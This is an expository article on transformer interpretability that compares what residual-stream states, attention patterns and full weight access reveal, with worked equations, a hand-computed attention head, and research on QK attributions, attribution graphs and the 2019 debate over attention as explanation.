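# What attention patterns show that residual-stream states do not in transformer interpretability

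## Residual states, attention patterns and the three levels of access

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, uses many layers of arithmetic to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what this arithmetic does. For example, they might investigate which part of the network retrieved a name from three sentences back, and why it retrieved that name rather than another.

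Much of the work in transformer interpretability relies on residual states and attention patterns. A residual state is a vector that the transformer keeps for each token and updates layer by layer. An attention pattern is a table of the share that each token took from each earlier token, and each of the network's many attention heads has its own table. The model computes the patterns from the states, so the two overlap. How much they overlap for an outside observer depends mostly on whether the observer also has the model's weights, the learned numbers that stay the same for every input.

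### How one layer works

The network first looks up a vector for each token in a table. The vector for the token at position $i$ is its first residual state, $x_i$, a list of $d$ numbers, with $d$ ranging from the hundreds in small models to the tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer then adds a vector to this state. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Every component reads from the stream through a matrix and writes back by addition, and what a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, another matrix turns the state into a number for each token in the vocabulary, and these numbers are converted into probabilities for the next token.

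A layer has two blocks, an attention block and then a feed-forward block, and modern models normalise the state before each of them. The common recipe, RMSNorm, divides the state by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant:

$$n(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2}}$$

Doubling a state therefore doesn't change what the block reads from it. LayerNorm, an older variant, also subtracts the mean. We can fold the constants $\gamma$ into the next matrix, so the formulas for a single head usually omit normalisation. In the next few lines, $x$ is a state that has already been normalised.

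The attention block consists of heads that run side by side. Each head multiplies every state by three matrices of its own and gets a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. These are short vectors of $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers, often 64 or 128. Roughly, the query at position $i$ encodes what that position is looking for and the key at position $j$ encodes what that position has on offer. The head compares them with a dot product, and this gives the attention score:

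$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{x_i^\top M x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad M = W_Q^\top W_K$$

$M$ is the query-key (QK) map. A softmax then turns the scores in each row into positive weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{s_{ij'}}}$$

The sum stops at $i$ because a token in a language model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The table of all $A_{ij}$ is the head's attention pattern. Raising one score in a row lowers every other weight in that row, but adding the same constant to all the scores in a row leaves the weights unchanged.

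Finally the head takes the weighted average of the values and uses an output matrix $W_O$ to bring it back to length $d$. The two matrices on that route multiply out to a single one, the output-value (OV) map $W = W_O W_V$, and the head's output at position $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W x_j$$

Adding up all heads $h$, and putting normalisation back in, the whole layer comes to two lines:

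$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W^h n(x_j)$$

$$x_i^{\text{out}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + F\big(n(x_i^{\text{mid}})\big)$$

$F$, the feed-forward block, multiplies the state by a matrix that widens it, applies a simple nonlinear function to each coordinate, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that restores the original width. It processes each position separately, so attention is the only step in the layer that moves information between tokens. This is the basic reason to study attention patterns. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the layer in nearly this form, with separate symbols for the state after attention and the state after the feed-forward block.

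Writing a head as $M$ and $W$ instead of as four matrices is "horribly inefficient" for computation, according to Elhage and colleagues, but it makes the head's structure clear. $M$ determines where the head reads from, and $W$ independently determines what it carries over. Both are $d \times d$ matrices of rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$, so a head reads from and writes to only a small subspace of the residual stream. The effective subspace can be even smaller. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in Gemma 3-4B-IT, where $d_{\text{head}} = 256$, a median of 70 dimensions held 90% of the QK map's squared singular values.

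One of the errors that Elhage and colleagues found in small one-layer models illustrates the split between the two maps. When a head attends from "in" or "at" to an earlier "keep", its OV map raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay", which is right for "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But attending to "keep" has the same effect from either word, so a single head that raises the probability of both phrases must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

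They also describe a thought experiment in which the model runs once to save every head's attention pattern, then runs again with those patterns held constant. In a model that has only attention layers, and ignoring normalisation, the outputs of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because all of attention's nonlinearity is in the patterns. With several layers, the patterns also depend on one another, since the states that enter a later head contain what earlier heads wrote. A previous-token head and an induction head work together in this way.

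$M$ alone does not encode word order. Some models add a position vector to the first residual state, so the states carry this information. Many recent ones use rotary position encoding, which rotates the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ by angles proportional to $i$ and $j$ before taking their dot product. The two rotations combine into one, $R_{j-i}$, that depends only on the distance between the tokens. The score becomes $x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K x_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, so the same two states can get different scores at different distances. In effect, the head has one QK map per distance. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) points out that the scores therefore depend on positional information that the residual stream does not contain.

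### One head worked by hand

Suppose three tokens have the states $x_1 = (1,0,0)$, $x_2 = (0,1,0)$ and $x_3 = (0,0,1)$, and one head with $d_{\text{head}} = 2$ updates the third token. We ignore normalisation and position. The head's QK map $M$ is zero everywhere except for $2\sqrt{2}$ in the third row and first column. Then $x_3^\top M x_1 = 2\sqrt{2}$, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}} = \sqrt{2}$ gives the first token a score of 2. The other two tokens score 0.

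The exponentials of 2, 0 and 0 are 7.389, 1 and 1, which sum to 9.389. Dividing each by this sum gives the third row of the attention pattern, with weights of about 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107.

Now let the OV map send the three states to $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, with a zero in the third coordinate each time. The output is

$$0.787\,(1,0) + 0.107\,(0,1) + 0.107\,(1,1) \approx (0.893,\ 0.213)$$

(The figures above use the unrounded weights. The rounded weights give 0.894 and 0.214.) The head adds its output to the third state, which becomes $x_3^{\text{mid}} = (0.893, 0.213, 1)$. If the feed-forward block then adds $(-0.3, 0.5, 0)$, the state that leaves the layer is $x_3^{\text{out}} = (0.593, 0.713, 1)$.

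A token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Had the third value been $(10,10)$ instead of $(1,1)$, the third token would have added about $(1.07, 1.07)$ with a weight of 0.107, more than the first token added with a weight of 0.787. Ferrando and colleagues warn that attention weights alone do not account for the size of the vectors they multiply.

### What each level of access reveals

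An observer with state-only access may read the residual states at the boundaries between layers, and sometimes overwrite them, but sees no attention patterns and has no weights. Pattern access adds the pattern of every head. Weight access means possession of the parameters, and with them the ability to run the model on any text and look at anything. In the worked head the three come to this:

| Access | What the observer holds | In the worked head |
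|---|---|---|
| State-only | Residual states at layer boundaries | $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(0,0,1)$ going in; $(0.593, 0.713, 1)$ coming out at the third position |
| Pattern | The same, plus every head's pattern | Also 0.787, 0.107, 0.107 |
| Weight | All parameters | Also $M$, $W$ and the feed-forward block, and so the scores 2, 0, 0 and every value |

Pattern access gives the observer the differences between scores, but not the scores themselves. The logarithm of 0.787/0.107 is 2, so the observer learns that the first token scored 2 more than the others, but scores of 5, 3 and 3 would have produced the same row. The row also doesn't show what the head copied, because that information is in $W$.

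State-only access leaves out attention patterns, and it also gives the observer coordinates without any account of what the axes represent. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior.

These levels correspond to options in ordinary software. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* describes two such options in the company's library, the most widely used for running open models. One returns the hidden states, with one set for the embeddings and one for the output of each layer. The other returns the attention weights after the softmax, as a table of positions by positions for each head. A program that sets only the first option has state-only access, even if the attention weights were also available. Some models normalise the last hidden state before returning it, so that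 entry may not be a raw residual state like the rest.

The literature on outside audits uses coarser categories. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts access into black-box (outputs only), grey-box (some internals, such as hidden activations or log-probabilities) and white-box (full access, including gradients and fine-tuning). State-only access and pattern access both count as grey-box, so an auditor promised "grey-box access" could get either.

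What an observer can learn also depends on where in the layer they read the state. If they can read $x_3^{\text{mid}}$, they can subtract $x_3$ to get $(0.893, 0.213, 0)$, which is exactly what attention contributed. If they can read only $x_3^{\text{out}}$, subtracting $x_3$ gives $(0.593, 0.713, 0)$, the sum of the attention and feed-forward updates. Infinitely many pairs of updates have that sum, so the observer can't separate the two without the weights. In a real layer, even the difference computed from $x_3^{\text{mid}}$ is a total over all heads, perhaps 32 of them, and doesn't show what each head contributed.

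Research tools tend to offer more detailed access. TransformerLens, a library built for interpretability work, has separate reading points for the residual stream before a layer, after attention and after the whole layer, and for the attention scores before the softmax and the pattern after it (*TransformerBridge Model Structure*). The Hugging Face option returns only layer outputs, and many deployed methods are in effect limited to the same point. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) surveyed 20 interpretability methods that someone might want to run inside a live model and chose ten to represent them. Six of the ten read or write only after the feed-forward block. Only one reads the attention weights, which the usual fast attention code never stores.

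### Why the question needs withheld weights

An observer who has the states and the weights can always compute the attention pattern. The states at a layer boundary, taken after the feed-forward block, are the inputs to the next layer's attention block. The observer can compute the pattern from them deterministically by normalising them, multiplying by $W_Q$ and $W_K$, applying the positional rule, taking dot products, dividing by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, masking later positions and applying the softmax.

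Qasim and colleagues carried out most of this computation on real models. They studied the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. In six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, they recomputed the keys and values from residual states, and in layers with full attention the results matched the originals bit for bit. They then deleted the cache and had each model generate 30 tokens, always choosing the most likely one, and the output was the same as with the cache. Queries come from the states through the same kind of projection, so the attention pattern can be recomputed from the states too.

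The positional rule is the most likely source of error. In Gemma 3-4B-IT, 29 of the 34 layers use a sliding window, so each token attends only to a stretch of recent text. Qasim and colleagues describe these layers as counting positions from the start of the window. In these layers, the keys they rebuilt from absolute positions did not match the stored keys, though the values did. A shift of origin that applies equally to queries and keys cancels out of a rotary score, so it would change the attention pattern little or not at all. The observer still needs to know which positional rule a layer follows and how far back its attention reaches. Bit-for-bit equality also requires the same order of arithmetic operations as in the original run, because a different order changes the last digits.

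When a model's weights are public, a missing pattern is only an inconvenience, because a researcher can rerun the computation. It matters more when the developer releases the states but withholds $W_Q$ and $W_K$. An auditor then knows $x_i$ and $x_j$ in full but cannot compute $x_i^\top M x_j$. The claim by Qasim and colleagues that the residual stream is the model's only information-carrying state can obscure this limitation, because it concerns the model's own later computation, for which the weights are always available.

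### Features, probes and activation patching

Most of what people do with residual states involves one of three tools.

A feature is a direction in the space of states that represents a recognisable property, such as "this token is a first name" or "the text is in French". The further a state extends along the direction, the more strongly the property is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also count curved shapes as features, and they require that a feature predict the property and that changing the feature change the model's behaviour accordingly. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each state as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Many of the directions it finds may not meet the second requirement.

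A probe is a small classifier, often logistic regression, that a researcher trains to read a property from the states, such as part of speech, grammatical gender, or whether the model is about to give a false answer. Training one requires only the states and labelled examples, so probes suit state-only access. A successful probe shows that the states contain the information, but finding out whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

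Activation patching is the standard intervention. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves an internal state, runs it on a second prompt with the saved state in place of the one the model computed, and measures the change in the output. Barez and colleagues write the effect on an input $x$ as

$$m\big(f(x)\big) - m\big(f(x_{S \leftarrow \tilde h})\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $m$ a measure such as the score of the right answer, and $S \leftarrow \tilde h$ the replacement. The example in TransformerLens' *The Hook System* takes a few lines of code. It saves the output of block 5 on a clean prompt and overwrites the same point during a run on a corrupted prompt. Since the example swaps the states at every position at once, the rest of the run can only repeat the clean one, and this is what Qasim and colleagues found when they made such swaps at every layer between unrelated tasks: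 zero divergence in the output. To learn where information sits, a researcher swaps the state at one position and leaves the others alone. All of this requires permission to write as well as read, and none of it requires a pattern.

### Three views of the missing pattern

Researchers disagree about how much an observer loses without attention patterns. Some consider the patterns indispensable because, for many prompts, the crux of the computation is why a head attended where it did. Kamath and colleagues found that traces that leave this out can be useless. Others think the residual-stream states are enough, because they determine everything the model does afterwards, as Qasim and colleagues showed, and anyone who can read and overwrite them can test what matters without consulting attention weights. A third view is that an observer can reconstruct a missing pattern. *Finite Probes Suffice*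 (2026) gives an algorithm that does this for a single head in isolation, recovering its attention weights and both of its maps from its outputs on inputs the observer chooses.

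## The view that attention patterns are indispensable

Researchers who study circuits try to explain an output as a sequence of steps. One component writes information at one position, a head carries it to another, and a later component uses it there. Residual states are good evidence about what is present at each position, but much weaker evidence about how it got there. Suppose a text mentions Sally twice, and the state at the last token has a large component along a feature for "Sally". Either mention could be the source, any of several dozen heads in any earlier layer could have copied it, or the model could have guessed the name from context without copying anything. The attention patterns narrow this down a lot. A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so a head that gave the first mention a weight of zero took nothing from that position.

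*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) notes that an attention weight depends on the states of several tokens, so methods that extract a single token's representation can't recover it. Even an observer who has the states of all the tokens still needs the QK map that combines them to compute the weight.

Most of the argument for attention patterns concerns why a head attended where it did. That question became pressing in 2025, when a new method for tracing circuits left it unanswered.

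### Attribution graphs with frozen attention

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the attribution graph, a map of the steps a model took on one prompt. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the model's feed-forward blocks using a very large set of features, of which only about a hundred are active at any token. They then run the model on a prompt and draw a node for each active feature, each input token, each likely output token and each error that the imitation left behind. An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

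$$E_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount that one unit of it adds to the target's input. If a single head $h$ connects the two, carrying information from position $j$ to position $i$, and we ignore normalisation, then

$$w_{s \to t} = A^h_{ij}\; e_t^\top W^h d_s$$

Here $d_s$ is the direction the source feature writes, $e_t$ is the direction the target feature reads, and $W^h$ is the head's OV map. A real edge sums every such route between the two features, including those that pass through several heads in turn.

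The edges are linear because Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns. They record $A^h_{ij}$ during the run and then treat it as a constant, as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment with saved patterns. They also freeze the normalisation denominators. The input to each feature therefore equals the sum of its incoming edges, so a researcher can calculate what share of it came from each source.

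Each edge in an attribution graph sums over attention heads, so it doesn't identify which heads carried the information. The graph also treats attention patterns as constants, so it can't explain why heads attended where they did. In one published example, the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues guess that the word acted mainly by changing where heads attended, which the graph can't show.

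On other prompts the omission is worse. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continued with "Sally". The graph shows a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", but it has no node or edge for the more interesting part, which is how the model picked out that token from all the others.

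Ameisen and colleagues called their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases where attention was central, and said they had concentrated on case studies where it was not. Kamath and colleagues repeated this judgment in July 2025 and said a useful trace would need to show which heads carried an edge and why those heads attended where they did. They then built a method to show both.

### Explaining a single attention score

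The method starts from the fact that an attention score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the query-side state and also linear in the key-side state. If we can write each state as a sum of parts, we can multiply out the score as if it were a product of two brackets. Kamath and colleagues get the parts from sparse autoencoders that they train on the residual stream at each layer:

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(x_i)\, d_a + b + \varepsilon_i$$

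In this sum, $f_a(x_i)$ is the activity of feature $a$ at position $i$, $d_a$ is the feature's direction, $b$ is a constant bias, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Putting this expression into the score for both positions gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\Big[\sum_{a,c} f_a(x_i)\, f_c(x_j)\; d_a^\top M d_c \;+\; \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } \varepsilon\Big]$$

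Each term in the sum pairs one query-side feature with one key-side feature, and the terms add up exactly to the score. The last step is to sort the terms by size and read the labels of the features in the largest ones. Kamath and colleagues call the result a QK attribution and note that earlier researchers had used the same strategy in less depth.

In an invented example, a head is scoring "Aunt" from the position of "Sally". The state at "Sally" contains the feature "first name" at strength 2 and "family topic" at strength 1, while the state at "Aunt" contains "title before a name" at strength 3 and "female relative" at strength 1.

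| Query-side feature | Key-side feature | $d_a^\top M d_c$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| first name (2) | title before a name (3) | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| first name (2) | female relative (1) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| family topic (1) | title before a name (3) | 0 | 0 |
| family topic (1) | female relative (1) | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The total is 2.8 before dividing by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, and nearly all of it comes from first-name queries matching title keys. Examining the two states separately could not have revealed this, because the third column comes from the weights.

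Real lists are much longer. A hundred active features on each side make 10,000 pairs, and Ameisen and colleagues had pointed out this quadratic growth as a drawback. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes how to shorten the list by training a mask that removes the feature pairs a head does not need to reproduce its pattern.

### Dividing an edge among the heads

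Knowing why a head attended somewhere is only useful if that head mattered. Kamath and colleagues therefore split each edge into head loadings, one per head. For a source feature at position $j$ and a target feature at position $i$ in the next layer, with directions $v_s$ and $v_t$, the part of the edge that passes through attention is

$$\sum_h a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^\top W^h v_s\big)\, A^h_{ij}$$

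and each term is the loading of one head. The bracket measures how well the head's OV map turns the source feature into the target feature. The last factor is the attention weight. So even this method, built by people who think attention is often the crux, does not take a large attention weight alone as a sign of importance.

The restriction to adjacent layers keeps the number of routes between features manageable. Information can pass through a different head in each layer, so the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. With 32 heads per layer, two layers already allow 1,024 routes through two heads. Using features at every layer breaks these routes into single steps. However, effects through the feed-forward blocks are then no longer linear, so an attribution may hold only for the prompt being studied.

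### Three prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues used both tools to revisit the "Aunt Sally" example. A small set of heads carried the edges from "Sally" to the output. Their QK attributions combined two heuristics, a search for any name and a search for the names of aunts and uncles. To test this, they took the roughly 3–10% of heads with high loadings and scaled the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only where they entered these heads' QK calculation. Removing the features there made the model stop repeating "Sally" and predict generic aunt names.

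They suspect they had to steer so many heads because later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many.

The state at "Sally" contained the information that this was an aunt's name because a different group of heads had carried it over from the first "Aunt". Their scores came mostly from "first name" features on the query side interacting with "title preceding name" features on the key side. A researcher looking only at the pattern would probably have described these heads as attending to the previous token. The attribution suggests a more selective rule, although Kamath and colleagues set aside the effect of position, which presumably matters here.

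The multiple-choice case asks "In what year did World War II end?" and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The original graph traced the answer "B" only as far as the token "B". The QK attributions show that the relevant heads attended to "correct answer" features on the key side. On the query side, a constant bias made the heads favour correct answers, and features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question strengthened this effect. Kamath and colleagues then changed only the key side, weakening the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B and injecting them on those of A or C. They treat the resulting changes in the model's answer as validation. The analysis mostly did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the inputs from other tokens were absorbed into error nodes.

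The banana example is the best argument for this approach. When asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", Haiku answers "Yes". When "yellow" is changed to "red", it answers "No". Working backwards from these answers, the researchers found a feature for plausible properties behind "Yes" and a feature for discordant statements behind "No". Both received strong input from a similar mixture of banana features and generic noun features at the "banana" token. The mixture differed slightly between the prompts, but the differences didn't explain the opposite answers.

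Different heads carried the edge in the two prompts. Kamath and colleagues call those in the yellow prompt concordance heads and those in the red prompt discordance heads. Yellow on the query side and banana on the key side raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while red and banana had the opposite effect. The heads seem to check the match directly through their QK maps, and the verdict depends on which set carries the edge. The researchers had expected the model to work out the color of a banana and compare it with the color in the prompt, but they found no clear evidence of this.

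An intervention on the yellow prompt supports this reading. It added a "red" feature and subtracted a "yellow" one, only on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads stopped attending to "banana", the discordance heads started, and the answer flipped to "No". Scaling up the output of a single such head also flipped the answer. The same heads behave similarly on "18+5=23?", where the concordance heads attend more from "23" to the second number when the sum is right.

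An observer with access only to residual-stream states could have told whether the model regarded the claim as true, because those states contain the features for plausible and discordant statements, each active in only one of the prompts. But it would have been very hard to work out how the model reached that conclusion, since the observer would have seen nearly the same features at "banana" in both runs and a different conclusion at the color.

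### Why similar states need not attend to each other

A missing attention pattern can't be reliably filled in by assuming that tokens attend to tokens with similar states, because at least one head does nearly the opposite. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting attention heads, describes this head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", although Kidd is better known as a Net. In a sentence the researchers wrote themselves, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid.

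To test the idea systematically, they generated 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are in a certain country when one of them is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. They call this same-set suppression.

The QK map is responsible, because it turns a mild similarity between a country and its own cities into a strong negative one. Luger and colleagues measured cosine similarity, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) to +1 (the same direction). In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a mean similarity of +0.17. After the head's query and key projections, and with the average across countries and across cities subtracted, it was −0.47, compared with about zero (+0.01) for cities in other countries.

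The algebra allows this because the score is $x_i^\top M x_j$, not $x_i^\top x_j$, and $M$ can stretch, rotate, discard or reverse any direction. For example, suppose a country is at $(1, 0)$, one of its cities at $(0.9, 0.4)$ and a foreign city at $(0, 1)$. The domestic city has the higher ordinary dot product with the country, 0.9 against 0. If $M$ flips the sign of the first coordinate and drops the second, the domestic city scores −0.9 and the foreign one still scores 0. With only these two tokens, the softmax gives the foreign city about 71% of the weight, the reverse of the order similarity would suggest. Each head has its own $M$, so no single measure of similarity between two states can match them all.

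Luger and colleagues found the opposite distortion in the head that selects multiple-choice answers. Its key projection mapped various features for relevant content close together, although they were almost at right angles in the residual stream. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues question the common belief that tokens in image models attend to similar tokens, and point out that dissimilar ones can supply useful context.

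Same-set suppression also shows that a pattern can explain little without the states. In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written Zambian features at "a", which caused the later head to attend there. From the tokens alone, this attention looks like noise. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With the 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27, which fits the hypothesis, though less well than the city sentences do. The researchers think they have isolated only part of what this head does, since many of its strongest natural examples don't obviously fit the hypothesis.

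### Other ways to explain a pattern

QK attributions depend on a good set of features, and training one is expensive. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid this by working directly with queries and keys. The researcher picks a property, collects keys that match the query on that property and keys that don't, and computes

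$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

If the two sets of keys differ only in the chosen property, everything else cancels in $\Delta C$. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the directions in which the head's queries and keys encode the property, and the number of large singular values gives the property's dimension. In a small artificial model with known dimensions, the method recovered them correctly as long as the head had enough dimensions for all the properties. When it didn't, the model encoded the properties in shared directions and the estimates failed.

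Lee and colleagues then studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B that pick out list items from a given category. Fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each took up one dimension. Swapping two tokens' coordinates in the resulting five-dimensional space moved attention from, for example, a fruit to an animal, far more effectively than swaps in a random space of the same size. The swaps didn't move all of the attention, so the heads must also use something else.

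For heads that recall which box holds which object, researchers separated a component for the object's order in the list (two or three dimensions) from one for its identity (nine or ten). They could then split each attention score into a part due to order, a part due to identity, and an unexplained remainder. Showing the remainder is useful, but the method can find only properties that the researcher already thought to look for.

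Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for rules that hold across prompts. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 small, then used the weights to calculate how strongly a query feature attends to a key feature and how much that key feature promotes a given output feature. When both values are high, they give a rule, such as "this feature activates when 'If' is followed later by 'then'". About 100 such rules describe most of the features well, though the fit gets worse in later layers.

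Some of Friedman and colleagues' rules concern what must be absent. One feature responds to the end of a web address unless "twitter" appears in the text, because "twitter" draws attention away from the token that would have activated the feature. Between 5 and 25% of the examples that satisfied a simple rule also contained such a distractor, and when the researchers inserted distractors, the feature's activity fell. Looking through the examples that activate a feature most strongly would rarely reveal this, because those texts lack the distractor.

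In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) change the model instead of the way it is analyzed. They add a gate to every query-key pair and continue training with a penalty on open gates, while keeping the prediction loss close to its original value. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention connections, with a loss of about 3.50, compared with 3.48 originally. OLMo-7B, a larger open model, ended up using 0.44%, with a loss of about 2.29, compared with 2.25 originally.

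In the retrained GPT-2, accounting for 90% of an edge in an attribution graph took on average 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80% of the link from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Features for "opposite" and "large" drove the keys of those five heads, which broadly agrees with what Kamath and colleagues found when Haiku completed a similar prompt in French. But these smaller explanations describe the retrained model. The original does spread the work over that many heads, and an auditor who has to explain a deployed model can't replace it with a retrained one.

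Another approach replaces the attention layer with an interpretable imitation, as transcoders do for the feed-forward blocks. A multi-token transcoder, which Anthropic researchers described on the Transformer Circuits Thread, gives each feature its own mixture of the original heads' patterns, so it still takes those patterns as given. Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) instead learns its own QK maps.

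The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined Lorsa with transcoders into what they call a complete replacement model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents a version for Qwen3-1.7B. Its graphs add attention nodes to the usual ones, and each attention node lists the query and key features that contributed most to where it attends. Luger and colleagues caution that all these designs let each unit write in only one direction, so a single behavior such as copying is split across many units. A replacement may also reproduce a layer's output by a different mechanism than the layer itself uses, a risk Ameisen and colleagues raised about their own transcoders.

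### Competition in the softmax, and the need for weights

A QK attribution explains one score, but an attention weight also depends on every other score in the row. In the head worked by hand earlier, the first token scored 2, the others scored 0, and the first token received a weight of 0.787. If the second token's score rises to 3, the first token's weight falls to about 0.26, though its own score and the explanation of that score haven't changed. Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions at every position, including negative ones, but they have no automatic way to find which competing tokens mattered. Luger and colleagues note that a head could implement "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by scoring A higher than B. They study one query and one key at a time, which would miss this. The absence rules of Friedman and colleagues capture some of this competition in one small model.

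All these explanations require more than the patterns, which is a more serious difficulty for anyone working from outside. A QK attribution uses $M$, a head loading uses the OV map, and contrastive covariances use the queries and keys. Sparse post-training requires the weights because it changes them. Anyone who has the weights can recompute the patterns from the states, so this research makes a stronger case for weight access than for pattern access.

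Access to attention patterns would still have helped in the banana case. An auditor with states and patterns but no weights could have compared the two runs and seen one group of heads attend from the color to "banana" when the statement was true and another group when it was false. Activation patching at the "banana" position might well have missed this clue, because the features there were so similar. But the auditor could not have shown that a match between yellow and banana caused the difference, or worked out from the patterns what either group of heads wrote into the residual stream.

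## The view that residual states are enough and attention weights mislead

The case for working from residual states starts with the same equations as the case for patterns. Attention changes a state only by adding to it, so whatever a head moves ends up in the state, and later layers take only the state as input. If two different sets of patterns wrote the same vectors, the rest of the model's computation would be the same.

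Value vectors matter too, as in the head worked through earlier. A head can give a token 90% of its attention and still add almost nothing to the residual stream if the token's value vector is close to zero. So an observer who wants to know what the model has computed by some point in a text should look at the state there, and treat the attention pattern as a hint at most. Much of the distrust of attention weights, though, comes from a 2019 dispute about a different kind of network.

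### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Many text classifiers at that time were recurrent networks with a single attention layer. The network read a text word by word, usually in both directions, and kept a hidden state for each word. The attention layer averaged the hidden states using learned weights, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. Researchers often highlighted the heavily weighted words in the text and presented these words as the reason for the prediction.

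Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice in two ways. First, they ranked words by attention and compared that ranking with rankings by other measures of importance, such as the gradient of the prediction with respect to each word. Their measure of agreement, Kendall's τ, is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.37 on film reviews but only about 0.1 on a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processes each word separately, agreement rose to about 0.65 on both tasks.

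Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but they found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave essentially the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights for that review changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. They found similar results for many texts. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records, where a few words determine the answer and changing the weights often changed a positive prediction.

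Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. In their main recurrent models, which typically averaged over ten or fewer sentences, 84 to 90% of decisions were unchanged by either this or the removal of a randomly chosen sentence. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But removing sentences or words in order of gradient often changed the decision in fewer steps than removing them in order of attention weight.

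Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but criticized the experiments that used substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen those weights separately for each text and detached them from the part of the network that computes attention, so the experiments didn't show that any trained model would produce them. A yes-or-no classifier also reduces a film review, which averages 179 tokens, to one number, so we should expect more than one set of weights to produce that number.

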